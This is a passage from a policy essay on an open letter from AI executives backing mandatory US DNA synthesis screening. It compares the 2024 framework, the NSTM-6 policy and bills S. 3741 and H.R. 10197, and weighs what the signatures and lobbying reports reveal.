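Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the letter too. Nobody from Nvidia, Mistral, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai signed it. The letter is about American law, so French and Chinese companies had less reason to sign, and the organizers may not have asked them. Nvidia's absence is more noticeable because it is an American company and published its own letter to policymakers, about open weights, the following month.

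Mark Zuckerberg didn't sign, but Wang's signature is a clearer endorsement of DNA screening than anything in Zuckerberg's August essay.

Many of the other signatories work in biology or national security, and some have a stake in the outcome. Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies sell DNA and already screen their orders, so a law would impose the same costs on their competitors. Aclid sells screening software and would gain customers. The founders of Red Queen Bio, in which OpenAI has invested, also signed. The list is therefore not a sample of neutral experts, though the signatories' interests don't make the proposal worse.

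The signatories describe the evidence on AI and biological weapons as "genuinely mixed" and say that support for screening doesn't depend on any particular view of AI. This wording probably made it easier for people who disagree about AI to sign the same letter. It also let Altman and Wang sign without accepting that their own companies' models, open or closed, had increased the need for screening. The letter does not mention open-weight models.

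Signing does not commit anyone to spend money. Under mandatory screening, DNA suppliers would have to check orders and keep records, and the government would have to write and enforce the rules. The signatories did not ask Congress to fund the work of either.

### The rules before the letter

DNA screening in the United States began as a voluntary practice. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), private organizations developed screening software for suppliers in the mid-2000s, after scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis in 2002. The government later added recommendations. In April 2024, it made it a condition of federal life-sciences funding that researchers buy synthetic DNA, and machines for making it, only from suppliers that followed ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

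The condition applied to the buyer, so a supplier that didn't need federally funded customers could ignore it. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, suppliers following the framework compared each stretch of 200 nucleotides (the letters of DNA or RNA) with known sequences of concern.

In May 2025, President Trump ordered the government to revise or replace the framework. The order also required a strategy for screening purchases made without federal money, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. The replacement was many months late when the June letter appeared.

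### The White House policy of November 2026

The White House issued its DNA screening policy, NSTM-6, on November 5, 2026, 15 months after the deadline in the president's order. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the policy's main requirements. The government will phase them in, and they will take full effect in October 2027.

Recipients of federal life-sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with software that NIST, the US standards institute, has verified. It must also check its customers, report flagged orders, and keep its records for at least eight years.

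The 50-nucleotide threshold and the 200-nucleotide figure in the 2024 framework measure different things. The older figure was the length of the stretch that software compared, while the new one is the size of the smallest order a supplier has to check. The low threshold still matters because a buyer can join short pieces into longer ones. Monrad and colleagues warn that new assembly methods have made screening gene-length orders insufficient on its own.

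NIST will also maintain the list of sequences of concern and test both the software and the suppliers. This addresses a weakness of the earlier system, in which some suppliers declared that they screened orders but screened them poorly. Verified software will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI.

The policy is strictest on benchtop synthesizers, which will have to refuse any job that verified software hasn't authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. Making this work is a large task. Monrad and colleagues say that, as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing these machines.

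The main gap in NSTM-6, as in the framework it replaced, is that it doesn't cover companies, private laboratories or individuals that take no federal research money. It encourages screening of all orders but provides no way to enforce this. A supplier that sells only to private buyers has little reason to pay for screening, and one that also sells to federally funded buyers can choose whether to screen its private customers.

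Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 suppliers sell DNA in the United States and 70 of them want federally funded customers. If 50 of those 70 screen everyone, a private buyer with bad intentions can still order from the remaining 50 suppliers without a check. In Sentinel Bio's model, the benefit of screening grows quickly only once coverage passes roughly 50%. NSTM-6 could therefore make federally funded science much safer while doing far less to stop malicious private buyers.

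A future president could also weaken or withdraw the policy, and NIST can do its part only if it has the money.

### Two bills in Congress

Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741) on January 29, 2026, more than four months before the letter. The bill would give the Commerce Department one year to write binding rules for anyone, including foreign suppliers, who sells synthetic DNA or RNA, or the machines that make them, to people in the United States.

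The bill also addresses buyers who split an order for a dangerous sequence among several companies. Suppliers would send information about suspicious orders to a shared system that protects customers' privacy and looks for pieces that belong together. Other provisions would reduce the burden on ordinary science. Universities with a good record could get faster checks, clearly harmless products could be exempt from customer screening, and suppliers could ask the government for help with ambiguous orders.

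S. 3741 doesn't specify how long suppliers must keep records, although record-keeping was one of the signatories' two main requests. The bill also contains no budget for Commerce or NIST.

| | 2024 framework | NSTM-6 | S. 3741 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to follow it | Buyers with federal life-sciences funding | Buyers with federal life-sciences funding | Everyone who sells synthetic DNA, RNA or synthesizers to people in the United States |
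| How the government checks suppliers | It relies largely on their own declarations | NIST tests suppliers and verifies their software | Audits and adversarial tests at random intervals |
| Main penalty | Few means of enforcement | Loss of funding and up to five years without eligibility | Damages of up to $500,000 for a person or $750,000 for a company |
| Status in November 2026 | Replaced | Issued, with full force from October 2027 | Not yet law |

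The House bill, H.R. 10197, has made no more progress. Its sponsors introduced it on August 31, 2026, and it went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026). On November 12, NTI urged the sponsors of both bills to combine them, aiming for a law early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. The June signatories had hoped for a law this session. Bills expire if they don't pass before a Congress ends, so the sponsors would have to introduce them again.

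The House did pass a different biosecurity bill, H.R. 3029, on July 21, according to *Rep. Andrea Salinas Celebrates the Passage of Two Bipartisan Bills* (2026), from her office. The bill concerns technical standards for screening, which could help suppliers that want to screen but would not require the others to start.

According to Quartz, opponents of a mandate argue that deciding which sequences are dangerous is subjective and that the costs could burden small companies. The first objection is a reason to update the list of dangerous sequences often and give suppliers expert help, and S. 3741 provides for both. The cost objection is more serious because large suppliers that already screen can absorb the cost of audits more easily than a startup can, so a badly written rule could protect them from competition. Hopkins identifies this kind of regulatory capture as a risk. The American Enterprise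 Institute's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) argues instead that uniform standards would help prevent capture, and notes that several screening tools are free. Free software reduces the cost of checking sequences, but small suppliers would still have to pay to check customers.

A US law would also address only part of the problem that open-weight models create. People can download weights in almost any country, and someone outside the United States could order DNA from a supplier with no American customers. Hopkins expects American rules to encourage screening abroad because foreign suppliers want access to the US market. This seems plausible for large exporters but not for a small company that sells only in its own region.

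### A cheap contribution to an expensive problem

A skeptic could say the AI executives gave up almost nothing by signing the June letter. A screening law would place requirements on DNA suppliers, not on the executives' companies or their AI models. Such a law also suits a company that wants governments to regulate physical materials and leave model weights unrestricted. Within two months, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Google had all signed Nvidia's letter against restricting open models.

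That sequence fits the skeptical reading, but it would look the same if the executives sincerely thought outside defenses work better than limits on models. Sayash Kapoor, who has argued for such defenses in his academic work, also signed the June letter. Amodei's signature is even harder to explain as an attempt to protect AI companies from regulation, because he also wants mandatory testing of powerful models before release.

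The favorable reading is that public support could help supply the enforcement that screening lacks. Donors can pay for better software and supplier visits, but they can't make an unwilling supplier use the software. Christine Wormuth, who runs the Nuclear Threat Initiative and signed the letter, wrote that voluntary measures "can leave dangerous gaps" and that government action is essential. *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, written by another signatory in *The Scientist*, argues that the law needs auditing and consequences, without which a regulation is in effect voluntary. It also favors one federal standard over separate state rules.

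Biosecurity groups had asked for such a law before the AI executives joined them, but Congress had not passed one. Support from some of the best-known people in technology could plausibly make legislators pay more attention. If so, a signature may be worth more to DNA screening than a grant of several hundred thousand dollars, even though it costs the signatory far less.

The favorable reading is probably right about what screening needs, but the skeptical reading is probably right that the executives gave up little by signing. Their support can still be valuable, though signing one letter is a small part of the work of passing a law. The executives could do more by backing a particular bill. Senator Cotton's office listed Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies, Ginkgo Bioworks, Aclid, the Engineering Biology Research Consortium and a national security commission as endorsers of S.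 3741. The list included no AI developer. The June signatories applauded "the legislative efforts currently underway" without naming a bill. An AI company could also ask Congress to fund NIST's new duties, which would help whether or not either bill passes.

Screening will still need political support after a law passes. Under S. 3741, Commerce would have to review its rules at least every two years, and NSTM-6 calls for a review at least every four. Monrad and colleagues say that AI agents may already have made many current screening protocols inadequate unless they are patched further. They accept that screening could become less reliable than they had hoped, in which case they might have to give it lower priority. A developer that relies on screening to justify publishing weights should also be prepared to reconsider.

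### What signatures and lobbying reports can prove

A signature shows that a person was willing to support a proposal publicly under their own name and title. It is weaker evidence of a company's policy, especially for Meta, whose chief executive did not sign. It also doesn't show whether the support changed anything.

The letter seems to have reached people in government. On June 24, Senator Jon Ossoff quoted it in his own letter about AI and biological safety to the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios. Ossoff (2026) named Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft AI as companies whose executives had signed, so the companies' support was useful to him. This does not show whether his letter affected the White House.

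The timing doesn't show whether the open letter influenced policy. NSTM-6 appeared five months after the letter, but the president had ordered it more than a year before the letter. Cotton and Klobuchar had also introduced their bill before the letter. H.R. 10197 came afterwards, and the letter may have encouraged its sponsors, but they could already have been drafting it for months. There is good evidence that the letter was meant to influence Congress, since Ben Brooks, a signatory, hoped that it "might help to spur progress on the Hill", according to Berkman Klein's *An Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026).

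Lobbying reports could show whether a company did more than let its executives sign the June letter. Under the US Lobbying Disclosure Act, companies that employ lobbyists file quarterly reports listing the issues their lobbyists raised (often with bill numbers), the chambers and agencies they contacted, and the total amount spent. A public letter doesn't count as a lobbying contact under the act, so the signatures don't show whether OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or Meta also had lobbyists work on S. 3741 or H.R. 10197. Anyone can search the reports for those bill numbers.

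An entry for S. 3741 in a company's lobbying report would show that its lobbyists had raised the bill, but not whether they supported it, because companies don't have to state a position. They also don't have to divide their spending by issue. Suppose a company reports spending $3 million in a quarter and lists 30 issues, including DNA screening and limits on open-weight models. Its report would look the same whether it had spent $1 million on open weights and made one phone call about screening, or the reverse.

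Comparing lobbying on DNA screening with lobbying on open weights is harder still. Lobbying on DNA screening is fairly easy to identify because it concerns two numbered bills. Lobbying on open weights could appear under a broad description such as "artificial intelligence policy", so a simple count of entries might understate it. Trade associations file their own reports, which don't show which member asked for the lobbying. Federal reports also leave out state lobbying, including any on California's Assembly Bill 1864, which would require DNA screening in that state.

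Congressional testimony, proposed changes to a bill and accounts from legislators' staff would be better evidence of influence, because they could show what a company asked for and whether it got it. But suppliers, biosecurity researchers and several AI companies all want a similar law, so it would still be hard to say how much any one of them had contributed.
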